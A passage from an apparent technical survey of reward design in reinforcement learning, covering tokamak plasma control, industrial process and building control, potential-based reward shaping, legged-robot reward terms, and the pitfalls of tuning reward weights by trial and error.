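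Forming an X-point is a discrete event that the agent has to discover. In one TCV task, the reward during training climbed to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there, sometimes for days, until the agent learned to divert the plasma. The TCV researchers shortened this plateau by starting some episodes partway through the discharge. Adishchev and colleagues instead added a bonus to the reward. Once the simulator has registered a diverted plasma ten times, with enough current and the X-points close enough to their targets, every further step receives 1 on top of the smooth minimum, which makes its reward at least as high as that of the best possible step before the bonus.

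About a dozen Lorentzian terms cover the current, density, position, shape, X-points and coil limits. Their tolerances are loose, as a comparison with the errors that end an episode shows:

| Quantity | Error that halves the score | Error that ends the episode | Score at that point | Larger final errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 50 kA | 50 kA | 0.50 | 10 kA | 0.96 |
| X-point position | 30 cm | 20 cm | 0.69 | 8 cm | 0.93 |
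| Worst boundary point | 60 cm | 20 cm | 0.90 | 10 cm | 0.97 |

The agent would gain little by reducing the final errors further. The smooth minimum also loses most of its effect when all scores are this high. With a = −5, a score of 0.93 counts only 1.2 times as much as a score of 0.97, so the combination is close to an ordinary average. The researchers suggest longer training and stricter margins to improve accuracy. Judging by the snowflake experiment on TCV, the stricter margins may be best introduced only after the agent has learned to form the X-points.

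Adishchev and colleagues tested the controller on 1,024 scenarios spread evenly over the range of targets, running each once:

| Target current | X-points formed | Held for at least 0.5 s | Held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All scenarios | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The researchers count a scenario as a success if the plasma becomes diverted at any point, and describe everything below 300 kA as reliably reachable. This standard is generous, since about a quarter of those scenarios did not stay diverted to the end. Most failures had a high current and a small plasma. The researchers believe that such plasmas are not feasible without external heating, in which case no reward would have helped, but they did not test this.

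As a side effect of the bonus, the agent made the plasma much taller around the transition than the targets specified. In one example, the target height-to-width ratio rose steadily from about 1 to 1.95 over 0.6 seconds. When the X-points formed at 0.21 seconds, the target was about 1.3, but the actual ratio was already 1.8. The same behaviour appeared in almost all the trained versions, across different settings and random seeds.

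A short deviation can increase the agent's total reward. Reaching the diverted phase 20 milliseconds sooner earns about 20 extra points, enough to make up for a score that is 0.3 lower for 60 milliseconds. Adishchev and colleagues intended the bonus to permit some deviation, and they argue that the taller shape makes the transition smoother and more stable. They may be right, but they report no controller trained without the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the deviation is needed for a stable transition or is just a result of the bonus.

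### Why targets suit this task

Tokamak engineers can specify targets in amperes and centimetres and check afterwards whether they met them. On TCV, they check with a reconstruction program that is separate from the reward calculation. Disagreement between the simulation and the machine is visible after a single discharge.

There are also few relevant quantities, and leaving one out of the reward tends to show up as a specific fault. The power supplies on TCV can get stuck when a coil current changes direction, so Degrave and colleagues added a term that discourages currents near zero. HL-3's power supplies allow each coil current to cross zero only once, so Wu and colleagues penalized further crossings.

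A simulator lets the agent lose thousands of plasmas during training without damaging anything. The termination limits keep it away from dangerous conditions and from those the simulator models badly. But a policy that has learned to stay within a limit in simulation can still cross it on the machine. Degrave and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee that disruptions will be avoided, and recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-off for machines that cannot tolerate them. On HL-3, the researchers also capped the change in each voltage command at 20 volts per millisecond, regardless of the policy's output.

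Some proposed rewards would have no fixed targets. Degrave and colleagues suggest maximising a plasma's performance or even its power production, and Adishchev and colleagues mention energy gain. Neither paper tests such a reward.

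## Process plants, buildings and data centres

Tokamak physicists can state most of what they want as targets. The owner of a factory or office building also has targets, but wants to meet them cheaply and without wearing out the equipment, and often wants more output. These other aims have no setpoint, and the weights determine how much accuracy on the targets the agent gives up for them.

### The Industrial Benchmark

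The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated machine with three controls. Velocity drives the machine's output, gain sets how responsive it is, and shift adjusts an internal calibration. High gain increases energy use (consumption), and the wrong shift increases wear (fatigue). A typical task is to move the output from 50 to a setpoint of 70 while keeping consumption and fatigue low.

The benchmark's standard reward is the negative sum of consumption and fatigue. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this encourages an agent to do nothing, so they added a term for the error. The raw squared error can be about 4,900 (the square of 70), while consumption is about 400. To balance them, the researchers chose

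r = −[((70 − output)/10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × fatigue]

Dividing the error by 10 makes the penalty 100 times flatter, not steeper as the paper states. The largest error penalty is now 49 and the consumption penalty is 2, so their ratio has risen from about 12 to 1 to about 25 to 1. The change is small, because the whole reward multiplied by 100 is the plain sum of the three raw costs with consumption and fatigue halved. Gu and colleagues state that the plain sum fails, but report no test of it.

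They describe consumption and fatigue as tie-breakers. This is true far from the setpoint, but the penalty for a lasting error of 3 is only 0.09 points per step, the same as for 18 units of consumption. An agent would therefore stay 3 below the setpoint if that cut consumption by more than 18 units per step.

The researchers trained 50 agents with each of three algorithms and compared them with a PI controller whose gain and shift stayed at the neutral value of 0. The PI controller reached the setpoint and had a return of −291.56 over 200 steps. The best agent learned to hold gain at −1 and shift at +1, and had a return of −204.92. A retuned PI controller with the same two settings had a return of −203.46. An error term alone would barely distinguish the two PI controllers, since both reach the setpoint of 70. The difference of 88 points in their returns comes mainly from consumption and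 fatigue.

Many of the agents were much worse. With two of the algorithms, training either solved the task or failed badly, and one failed agent drove the output to 100. That agent lost 9 points per step for error alone, compared with about 1 point in total for the best agent, so the reward did not cause the failure.

Gu and colleagues, who all work for a company that sells AI to manufacturers, conclude that reinforcement learning is best used to find settings for a conventional controller. However, the two settings it found were each at an end of the permitted range, so an engineer could have found them by trying the four combinations of minimum and maximum values.

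### Changing the grade of paper

A paper mill that switches grades produces waste until the new grade is within specification. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) simulates a switch that raises the basis weight (weight per square metre) and ash content while moisture stays the same. The controller adjusts stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed.

Let e be the sum of the three squared errors, each measured as a fraction of the old grade's value. The reward at each step is

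r = α[−e + exp(−e/0.01)] + (previous e − e) − λ × (sum of squared changes in the four inputs)

The bracket rewards closeness to the target. Its first part encourages the agent to approach from far away, and its second part, a narrow Gaussian, adds at most 1 point near the target. The next term rewards progress since the previous step, as in the reward for EXL-50U, and mainly guides learning. The last term penalizes abrupt moves, which can upset the process and wear out valves.

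The formula has no separate weights for the three quantities, but measuring errors relative to the old grade has the same effect as choosing some:

| Quantity | Old grade | New grade | Relative error at the start | Squared | Share of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis weight (g/m²) | 64 | 102 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 15% |
| Ash (%) | 7 | 17 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Moisture (%) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An error of 1 percentage point in ash counts as much as one of 9 g/m² in basis weight. In the simulated historical runs, basis weight contributed only about 6 per cent of e, judging by the average errors. This probably helps to explain why HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than the historical controllers but basis weight slightly worse. Durkin and colleagues call the loss intentional and suggest that it reflects the economics of a mill, but also say they did not tune the weights of individual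 quantities.

The same problem is more worrying in their second task, starting up a polymer reactor. The reward divides the polymer concentration by its target of 100 kilograms per cubic metre and the temperature by 350 kelvin. A reactor 35 degrees too hot therefore gets the same penalty as a concentration 10 kilograms per cubic metre below target, even though overheating can make the reaction run away. The reward has no separate temperature limit.

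The paper-machine reward also has no term for output. An agent could slow the machine from 1,000 to 800 metres a minute and incur only the small penalty for changing the speed.

HOFLON learns from logs instead of experimenting on the plant. One model predicts the return from each possible action, and another detects combinations of conditions and actions unlike those in the logs. At each step, the controller picks the action with the highest predicted return minus penalties for unfamiliarity and abrupt moves. The paper claims that HOFLON did better on average than the best transition in the historical data. But that data came from 100 simulated runs by PI controllers with randomly varied settings, so the comparison is little evidence of how HOFLON would perform against expert operators.

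### Comfort and cost in a heated building

In *Improving the learning process of deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025), Jacobs, Ghane and colleagues trained agents to heat a simulated block of 24 flats. Every ten minutes the agent chooses the temperature of the water that a central heat pump sends to the flats. In the simplest system, the reward is 0.3 times a score for low running costs plus 0.7 times a score for comfort. Because the two scores are added, the agent can give up some comfort to lower running costs.

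The researchers trained one agent with fixed settings and three with settings that changed during training. The settings were the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy. All four agents had the same reward. The results are for a simulated February with hourly electricity prices:

| Training | Cost | Primary energy (kWh) | Shortfall in room temperature (degree-hours a day) |
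|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings fixed | €346 | 4,932 | 2.7 |
| Learning rate falls | €347 | 5,128 | 2.3 |
| Discount factor rises | €180 | 2,926 | 38.6 |
| Both change | €331 | 5,278 | 2.0 |

The third agent nearly halved the bill by leaving the flats an average of 1.6 degrees colder than the occupants had asked for. Its discount factor started at 0.8, which gave it a horizon of only about 50 minutes early in training, too short for a slow heating system. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of training settings. The comfort score may have made recovery harder, because its S-shaped curve barely changes once the flats are very cold.

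The last agent spent 4 per cent less than the first but used 7 per cent more energy. It heated the water when electricity was cheap and let the water cool when prices were high. An owner who wanted to reduce energy use but rewarded the agent for reducing the bill would have used more energy.

### Cooling with a limit instead of a target

For cooling, designers often turn the temperature requirement into a constraint and leave only costs in the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network* (Willems, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2025) simulates three chillers that have to keep water at or below 25 degrees while the heat load varies. The objective counts the electricity used plus a penalty for each chiller start, equal to the electricity the chiller uses in four steps at full power. The penalty covers start-up losses and discourages wear.

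The reward does not depend directly on the water temperature below the limit of 25 degrees, although colder water absorbs more heat from its surroundings. If the water exceeds the limit, the agent loses 2 points and a backup controller turns every chiller to maximum. An ordinary step loses the agent slightly more than that on average, so much of the deterrent must come from the backup, which uses a lot of power and may incur several start-up penalties.

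The researchers compared the agent with a rule-based controller, the industrial standard, and with a model predictive controller. The latter uses a model of the plant and a forecast of the load to plan ahead at every step. The average costs over 30 new load profiles were as follows:

| Conditions | Learned agent | Predictive controller | Rule-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 448 | 450 | 512 |
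| Forecast 10% too high | 448 | 490 | 512 |
| Forecast 10% too low | 448 | 519 | 512 |
| Load 20% lower than in training | 391 | 380 | 463 |

The agent doesn't use a forecast, so forecast errors don't affect it. However, it has learned typical load patterns and loses its advantage when the load changes. It also exceeded the limit by 0.05 degrees. Willems and colleagues estimate that a small safety margin would raise the agent's energy cost by at most 1 per cent.

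DeepMind had already tested a similar division between objective and constraints on real equipment. Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents controlling the cooling systems of two commercial sites cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one and 13 per cent at the other. The objective was to reduce energy use, and the constraints covered temperatures and equipment operation.

### Human preferences in a bioreactor

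Some processes have no setpoint for their main product. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026), the task is to make as much penicillin as possible in a simulated batch. The biomass (the microorganisms that produce the penicillin) must stay below 3.7 moles per litre, or it may run short of oxygen. The written reward at each step is the penicillin concentration, minus the squared change in the feed rate, minus a large penalty for exceeding the biomass limit.

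Gerold and colleagues found that some agents trained in this setting fed the microorganisms far too much. Excess substrate, the nutrient in the feed, slows growth and so reduces later production, but the written reward has no term for it. The reward also gives no immediate credit for building up biomass, which speeds up later production.

These omissions don't necessarily make the reward wrong, because overfeeding already reduces the return by lowering penicillin production later in the batch. The agents were stuck in a poor solution and needed better guidance towards a goal that was already largely included in the reward.

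The researchers therefore asked a process expert to compare pairs of ten-minute segments from different runs. They turned some of the expert's habits into automatic rules, such as rejecting segments with too much substrate, and collected 2,133 preferences in total. A neural network learned a reward that gave the preferred segments higher totals. The researchers used this learned reward alone and also trained a hybrid that adds a learned correction to the written reward.

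They trained 25 agents on each reward, all starting from the same imperfect controller, and reported the best three. The score is the written reward without the penalty for exceeding the limit:

| Reward | Best agent | Second | Third | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 108.9 | 105.8 | 104.2 | 106.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 106.8 | 106.5 | 103.5 | 105.6 |
| Hybrid | 110.1 | 104.3 | 100.9 | 105.1 |

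The starting controller scored 96.4 and a full predictive controller 116.2. The hybrid produced the best agent, but its lead of 1.2 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 20 between starting conditions, and the written reward's top three agents had a higher average. The score also doesn't measure anything the expert values that the written reward leaves out. None of these nine agents exceeded the biomass limit in the tests.

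The length of the segments mattered more. With five-minute segments, the learned reward marked the biomass limit clearly but undervalued growth. With twenty-minute segments, the expert could see that more biomass led to faster production, and the best agent scored 111.5, but it broke the limit 283 times in 15,000 steps. Longer segments make a limit harder to locate because a preference between two segments does not show which moment made one of them worse. An equal mix of five-, ten- and twenty-minute segments gave three agents that all scored above 108 without breaking the limit. That result is better evidence for human preferences than the hybrid's.

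### From simulation to the plant

All five control studies from 2025 and 2026 described here tested their agents only in simulation. Willems and colleagues have a physical rig with three chillers, but their paper reports results from a model of it. They cite earlier work on coal-fired power plants, compressors and domestic hot water as steps towards industrial use, but describe real applications as still rare.

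One obstacle is the amount of experience an agent needs. The chiller agent trained on 200,000 runs of ten simulated minutes each, which add up to nearly four years of plant time. Real cooling systems follow daily cycles, and 200,000 runs of a day each would take more than 500 years.

Conventional methods also perform well. Durkin and colleagues cite predictive controllers in polyethylene plants that made grade changes 25 to 50 per cent faster, and large paper mills that sustained improvements of 28 to 35 per cent. Comparing a learned agent with a PI controller whose settings are random or neutral doesn't show that the agent could replace these systems.

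### Who sets the setpoints

Industry has precise setpoints, but someone has to choose them, often for economic reasons. The paper machine's setpoints come from the grade the customer ordered, and there is no physical reason to prefer 17 per cent ash to 14. In the block of flats, the occupants choose the room temperatures, while the agent chooses the water temperature, which is a setpoint for the heat pump. The agent changes it as often as every ten minutes in response to prices.

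Other setpoints exist to provide a safety margin. The rule-based chiller controller aims for 23.1 degrees only because the limit is 25, and its designers tuned the gap to keep the temperature below the limit as the load varies. A controller that anticipates the load can use a smaller gap and waste less cooling. Economic objectives tend to push a plant towards its limits. In the bioreactor, the predictive controller kept the biomass close to the maximum because more biomass makes more penicillin. The limit then works much like a setpoint, except that crossing it is far more serious than stopping short of it.

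Few of a company's higher-level goals are targets. *Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Wegmann, Gruenhag et al., 2025) discusses rewards for scheduling a factory, where managers want busy machines, low inventories, short production times and punctual deliveries. Only the delivery dates are targets in the ordinary sense. The other aims also conflict, since a queue of waiting orders keeps machines busy but increases inventory. Industry therefore has well-defined setpoints mainly at the lowest level of control, after managers and engineers have settled the trade-offs above it.

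### When the sensor is wrong

A biased sensor causes the same kind of control error as a badly placed thermometer. If the thermometer in the heated room reads half a degree too low, a PI controller holds the room at 22.5 degrees instead of 22, which takes an eighth more energy.

A less responsive controller passes on less of the bias. If a controller reacts only in proportion to the current error, the share of the bias that reaches the room is

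gK/(1 + gK)

where K is the change in heating per degree of error and g is the resulting change in temperature per unit of heating. With gK = 1, the room ends up a quarter of a degree warmer than it would with an accurate sensor. With gK = 9, the difference is 0.45 degrees. The more tightly a controller follows its sensor, the more fully it reproduces the sensor's fault.

Durkin and colleagues included random measurement noise in their simulated logs, but training with such noise does not prepare an agent for a constant bias, which does not average out over time as noise does. The choice of inputs can help a little. The chiller agent receives recent changes in temperature, which a constant bias does not affect, but it also receives a running average, which includes the full bias.

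Biased sensors are most dangerous when a controller leaves no safety margin. If the chillers' thermometer reads half a degree too low, a controller set to 23.1 degrees holds the water at 23.6, still well below the limit. An agent that has learned to run at 25 degrees would hold it at 25.5 and never trigger the backup.

Terms without a setpoint respond differently to faulty meters. An electricity meter that reads 5 per cent low has the same effect as lowering the energy weight by 5 per cent, which rarely changes much. A meter that misses part of the consumption does more harm. In the largest heating system that Jacobs and colleagues simulated, a gas boiler supplements the heat pump. If the reward counted only electricity, it would not penalise the boiler's gas use, and the agent could improve its energy score by burning more gas.

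## Terms that guide learning and terms that state the goal

Most terms in the industrial rewards measure something an owner cares about, such as warmth or energy use. The paper-machine reward also includes a term for progress since the previous step, mainly to help the controller learn. A term with this purpose is called a shaping term, and adding one is called reward shaping. Shaping can make a hard task learnable, but it can also change which behaviour receives the most reward.

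### Why designers add shaping terms

For many tasks, the reward that matches the goal most closely is given only for success. An untrained agent rarely succeeds by chance, so it learns very little from such a reward. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices will succeed about once in a million episodes. All the other episodes receive zero reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking failed attempts unless another term rewards partial progress.

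Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. To help the agent, the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it. Walking straight to the goal gives a discounted return of 14.5, of which 4.9 comes from the bonus. But the agent can also alternate between stepping forward and back forever. This earns a point on every other step, for a discounted return of 50.3, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

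This happened in an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal but not penalised for moving away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal (quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016). Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

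### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

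The proof only requires adding up the bonuses. In an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. The same is true of every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the potential of the last state is zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including nearly optimal ones, stays the same.

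In the example with the goal five steps away, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 then earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back loses 0.95.

| Behaviour | Reward for the goal | Bonus for steps forward only | Total | Potential-based bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.6 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
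| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All three behaviours collect the same 5 points from the potential-based bonus, so their totals differ only in the reward for the goal. The bonus still helps the agent learn, because the agent immediately gains points for a step forward and loses points for a step back.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, with a bonus of any other form, the agent's best policy may be a poor one for the original task, and the designer cannot rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

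### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation requires the γ in the bonus to equal the agent's discount factor and the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how nonzero final potentials can change which state an agent prefers. In the example, the agent can move to one of two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to give no bonus on the final move, but this only shifts the problem to the states just before the end.

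The rule also applies when an episode ends because time runs out. In the example above, an agent that runs out of time after starting its last move three steps from the goal should get a final bonus of 3 points. This brings its total bonus up to the 5 points that every other policy receives, so it isn't a reward for failure, even though it looks like one.

A progress term, which pays the fall in error since the previous step, has the form in the theorem if γ is 1 and the potential is minus the error. If the agent discounts later rewards, a small difference remains. Writing e for the old error and e′ for the new one,

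e − e′ = (e − γe′) − (1 − γ)e′

The first bracket is a potential-based bonus. The rest is an ordinary penalty on the error, at 1 per cent of full strength if γ is 0.99. Progress was the only term in the reward for the EXL-50U tokamak, so this small penalty was the entire objective.

The theorem is about the best policy and doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds it. A potential that points the wrong way can slow learning. The ideal potential is the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. In Klassen's example, an agent on a grid loses a point for each move, and moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 estimates how many moves remain, so the negative of that number is a reasonable potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates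 as one that uses the potential as its initial estimate of future reward, which it gradually corrects with experience.

### A test on a running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid. The baseline reward rewarded running and turning at the commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky actions, high torques, joint limits and falls. Two other rewards added three shaping terms to this baseline, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and symmetrical legs that do not twist. One gave the value of these terms at every step, and the other gave only the changes in their value. The researchers trained ten agents on each of the three rewards and compared them on the baseline terms alone.

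All three groups learned to run about equally well. The potential-based agents did slightly better than the baseline agents, and their results had a lower variance between runs (0.95 compared with 2.03). Directly shaped agents earned slightly less baseline reward than agents with no shaping. They maximised the shaping terms very early in training, which probably interfered with the rest of their learning. Earlier studies had found that potential-based shaping makes learning much faster on grids and other simple problems, but here the gain in speed was marginal. The main benefit was that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights.

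The agents without shaping ran with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this stance helped the agents avoid falling sideways early in training and then persisted, although it seemed to make fast turns worse. Both kinds of shaping corrected the stance.

The unshaped agents had probably not found the best policy, and the bonus helped the others avoid the same poor solution. This correction is consistent with the theorem that a potential-based bonus cannot change the best policy. The theorem did not strictly apply, however, because the researchers set γ to 1 in the bonus after finding that discounting there made training unstable. The agents used a γ of 0.99, so by the formula above, each shaping term acted as a direct reward at 1 per cent of its strength, which is probably too little to explain the straighter legs.

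### Sorting the terms of a walking reward

Rewards for legged robots usually contain many terms, and few of them have the potential-based form. In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones using a depth camera. Their reward has 23 task terms and a separate style term. The table sorts ten of the task terms by purpose. The sorting and the last column are inferences from the formulas, and no experiment has tested them by removing one term at a time.

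| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose | Likely effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Match with the commanded speed | 1.2 | Goal | The robot moves the right way at the cheapest speed |
| Yaw rate tracking | Match with the commanded turning rate | 1.0 | Goal | It turns only roughly as commanded |
| Joint limits | Joints beyond a soft limit | −10 | Limit | None, unless the best gait crosses the limit |
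| Torque limits | Torque above 80% of a motor's limit | −0.01 | Limit | None, unless the best gait crosses the limit |
| Body contact | Contact by anything except the feet | −10 | Limit | It may climb with a knee or a hand |
| Foot air time | Length of single-leg phases, up to 0.3 s | 1.0 | Guidance | It may shuffle on flat ground |
| Foot separation | Feet closer together than 15 cm | −1.0 | Guidance | It may place its feet closer together |
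| Upper body posture | Distance from a default pose | −0.3 | Guidance | It moves its upper body more freely |
| Action rate | Change in the action since the last step | −0.1 | Guidance | Its movements become jerkier |
| Leg torques | Squared torque in the legs | −0.00000015 | Guidance | Very little |

A limit term is zero while the robot stays within the limit, so it often has no effect on the best policy. Guidance terms apply almost all the time and can change the best policy even when the robot is walking well. For example, if all 23 action values change by 0.3 from one step to the next, the action-rate penalty is 0.21, as much as the robot loses by missing its commanded speed by 0.22 metres per second. The torque penalty is much smaller, at 0.0045 when twelve leg joints each produce 50 newton-metres.

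Guidance terms often have precise targets, but these are less well justified than a commanded speed. For example, *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a small humanoid for foot clearance, with a reference height of 0.04, presumably in metres. Four centimetres may be sensible on a flat floor but too low for a step. The printed formula also lacks an absolute value or a square, so taken literally it gives more reward the lower the feet are, and the most to a robot that drags them.

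### When the guidance is what the designer wants

Many robotics researchers would say that reward terms for gait state part of the goal, because they want the robot to walk in a particular way. A robot that shuffles at exactly the commanded speed may be unacceptable to the people around it. According to *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), the reward for air time encourages distinct steps instead of shuffling, and other terms discourage an overly wide stance and keep the soles level.

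If the designer wants the robot to lift its feet even when shuffling is the best way to earn the rest of the reward, potential-based shaping won't work. A potential-based bonus for lifting the feet doesn't change which behavior is optimal, so a well-trained agent will still shuffle. The designer needs a term that changes the optimum, and should declare it as a goal, give it a deliberate weight and measure how well the robot meets it.

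Papers differ in how openly they do this. *SSR* (2026) puts its style terms in a separate group with a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for locomotion and 0.25 for footholds. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) lists its reward for air time under regularization, a heading that usually covers penalties for effort and jerky movement.

Even a declared style term can be far stronger than its weight suggests. Lyu and colleagues use a network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from reference motions, and pay the robot according to the network's score d. The full reward is

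r = 0.8 × task reward + 0.16 × [exp(tanh(0.3d)) − exp(−1)]

Although the task coefficient is five times the style coefficient, perfect speed tracking adds only 0.019 per step, while the style term can add up to 0.38. This is because the task reward already includes a factor of 0.02, the length of a time step in seconds, and the style term does not. Raising the network's score from −1 to 1 adds 0.095, about five times as much as perfect speed tracking. The robot still completed 98 of 100 trials on real obstacles, presumably because the task and the reference motions mostly required the same movements.

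*FORGE* (Ghansah, An and colleagues, 2026) instead builds much of the gait into a reference motion. One policy learns to generate whole-body motions in a simplified model of the robot, where a clock keeps the two feet exactly half a cycle apart. A second policy then learns to track these motions with the full robot. Engineers can measure how far the robot departs from the desired gait.

Shi and Knox suggest asking why each objective matters, and adding shaping terms only if the remaining reward gives too weak a signal. Smooth actions, for example, might matter because jerky ones wear out the gears. The goal is then to reduce wear, and smoothness is a way of estimating it. If smoothness matters only because smooth agents learn faster, the term is guidance, and a potential-based version would be safer. Knox and colleagues, who found unsafe shaping in most of the driving rewards they reviewed,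 recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each.

Separate returns also let a designer test a guidance term by training agents with and without it and comparing them on the goal terms alone, as Jeon and colleagues did. If the agents trained with the term score higher, it has helped them learn. If they score lower and the designer still prefers their gait, the original goals left something out, and the term should be added to them.

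## Choosing and checking the weights

After sorting the terms of a reward by purpose, a designer still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Bryson's rule helps if every quantity has an acceptable limit, but most designers tune the weights by hand.

### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Their paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), studies the consequences on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

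The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by the agents' total score during training, and repeated the experiment with different settings. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking almost completely. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. With one reward, agents were fed for 2 to 10 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and for 43 to 51 steps at 0.8.

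Each result in the ranking was an average of only ten runs, so noise explains some of the disagreement. But the differences remained when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can therefore overfit it to the algorithm and settings used for tuning, and the reward may fail with others.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had at least passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. They tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and chose one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. An advantage of four fed steps per episode was enough to count as better, so this is a lenient test of overfitting. Some gaps were much larger. One participant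 gave up a reward that kept the agent fed for 28 steps per episode and chose one that kept it fed for 0.2.

A more serious problem was that 16 of the 30 final rewards did not express the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had chosen the four numbers by ranking the states from best to worst, without considering how long the agent would spend in each. One of them assigned these values:

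| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent on a lucky trip earns 0.3 on each step there, eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and loses 1 on each step back. It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so the best policy is never to eat. If the food is only three steps away, going to eat earns more than 0.4 per step, so the same reward works. The food and water moved at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so a participant who ran only a few trials could easily miss the fault.

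### When the exact weights hardly matter

Other tasks are much less sensitive to the choice of weights. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it, and a penalty for effort.

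Without the effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100 per cent success rate. Larger bonuses only slowed training, from 12 million steps at a weight of 8 to 24 million at 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference. But both terms were necessary. Agents without the distance term rarely found more than one button, and agents without the bonus touched the buttons from the side without pressing them.

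Effort weights of about 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on how the researchers measured effort. Above 10, most agents could press only the nearest button or none at all. Of the three terms, only effort conflicts with the task, because an arm uses the least effort when it hangs still. The bonus and the distance penalty both favour moving the finger to the button, so their ratio matters much less. Selder and colleagues advise leaving effort out at first and adding it only if the movements are unstable.

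How often the finger could earn the bonus also mattered. When it had to follow a moving target and could earn the bonus at every step, a weight of 8 made tracking worse, while weights up to 1 generally worked well. Many settings had only one to three training runs, and the study didn't compare learning algorithms, so it doesn't contradict the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

### Checking a driving reward before training

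A designer can find some faults in a reward function using arithmetic alone. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors.

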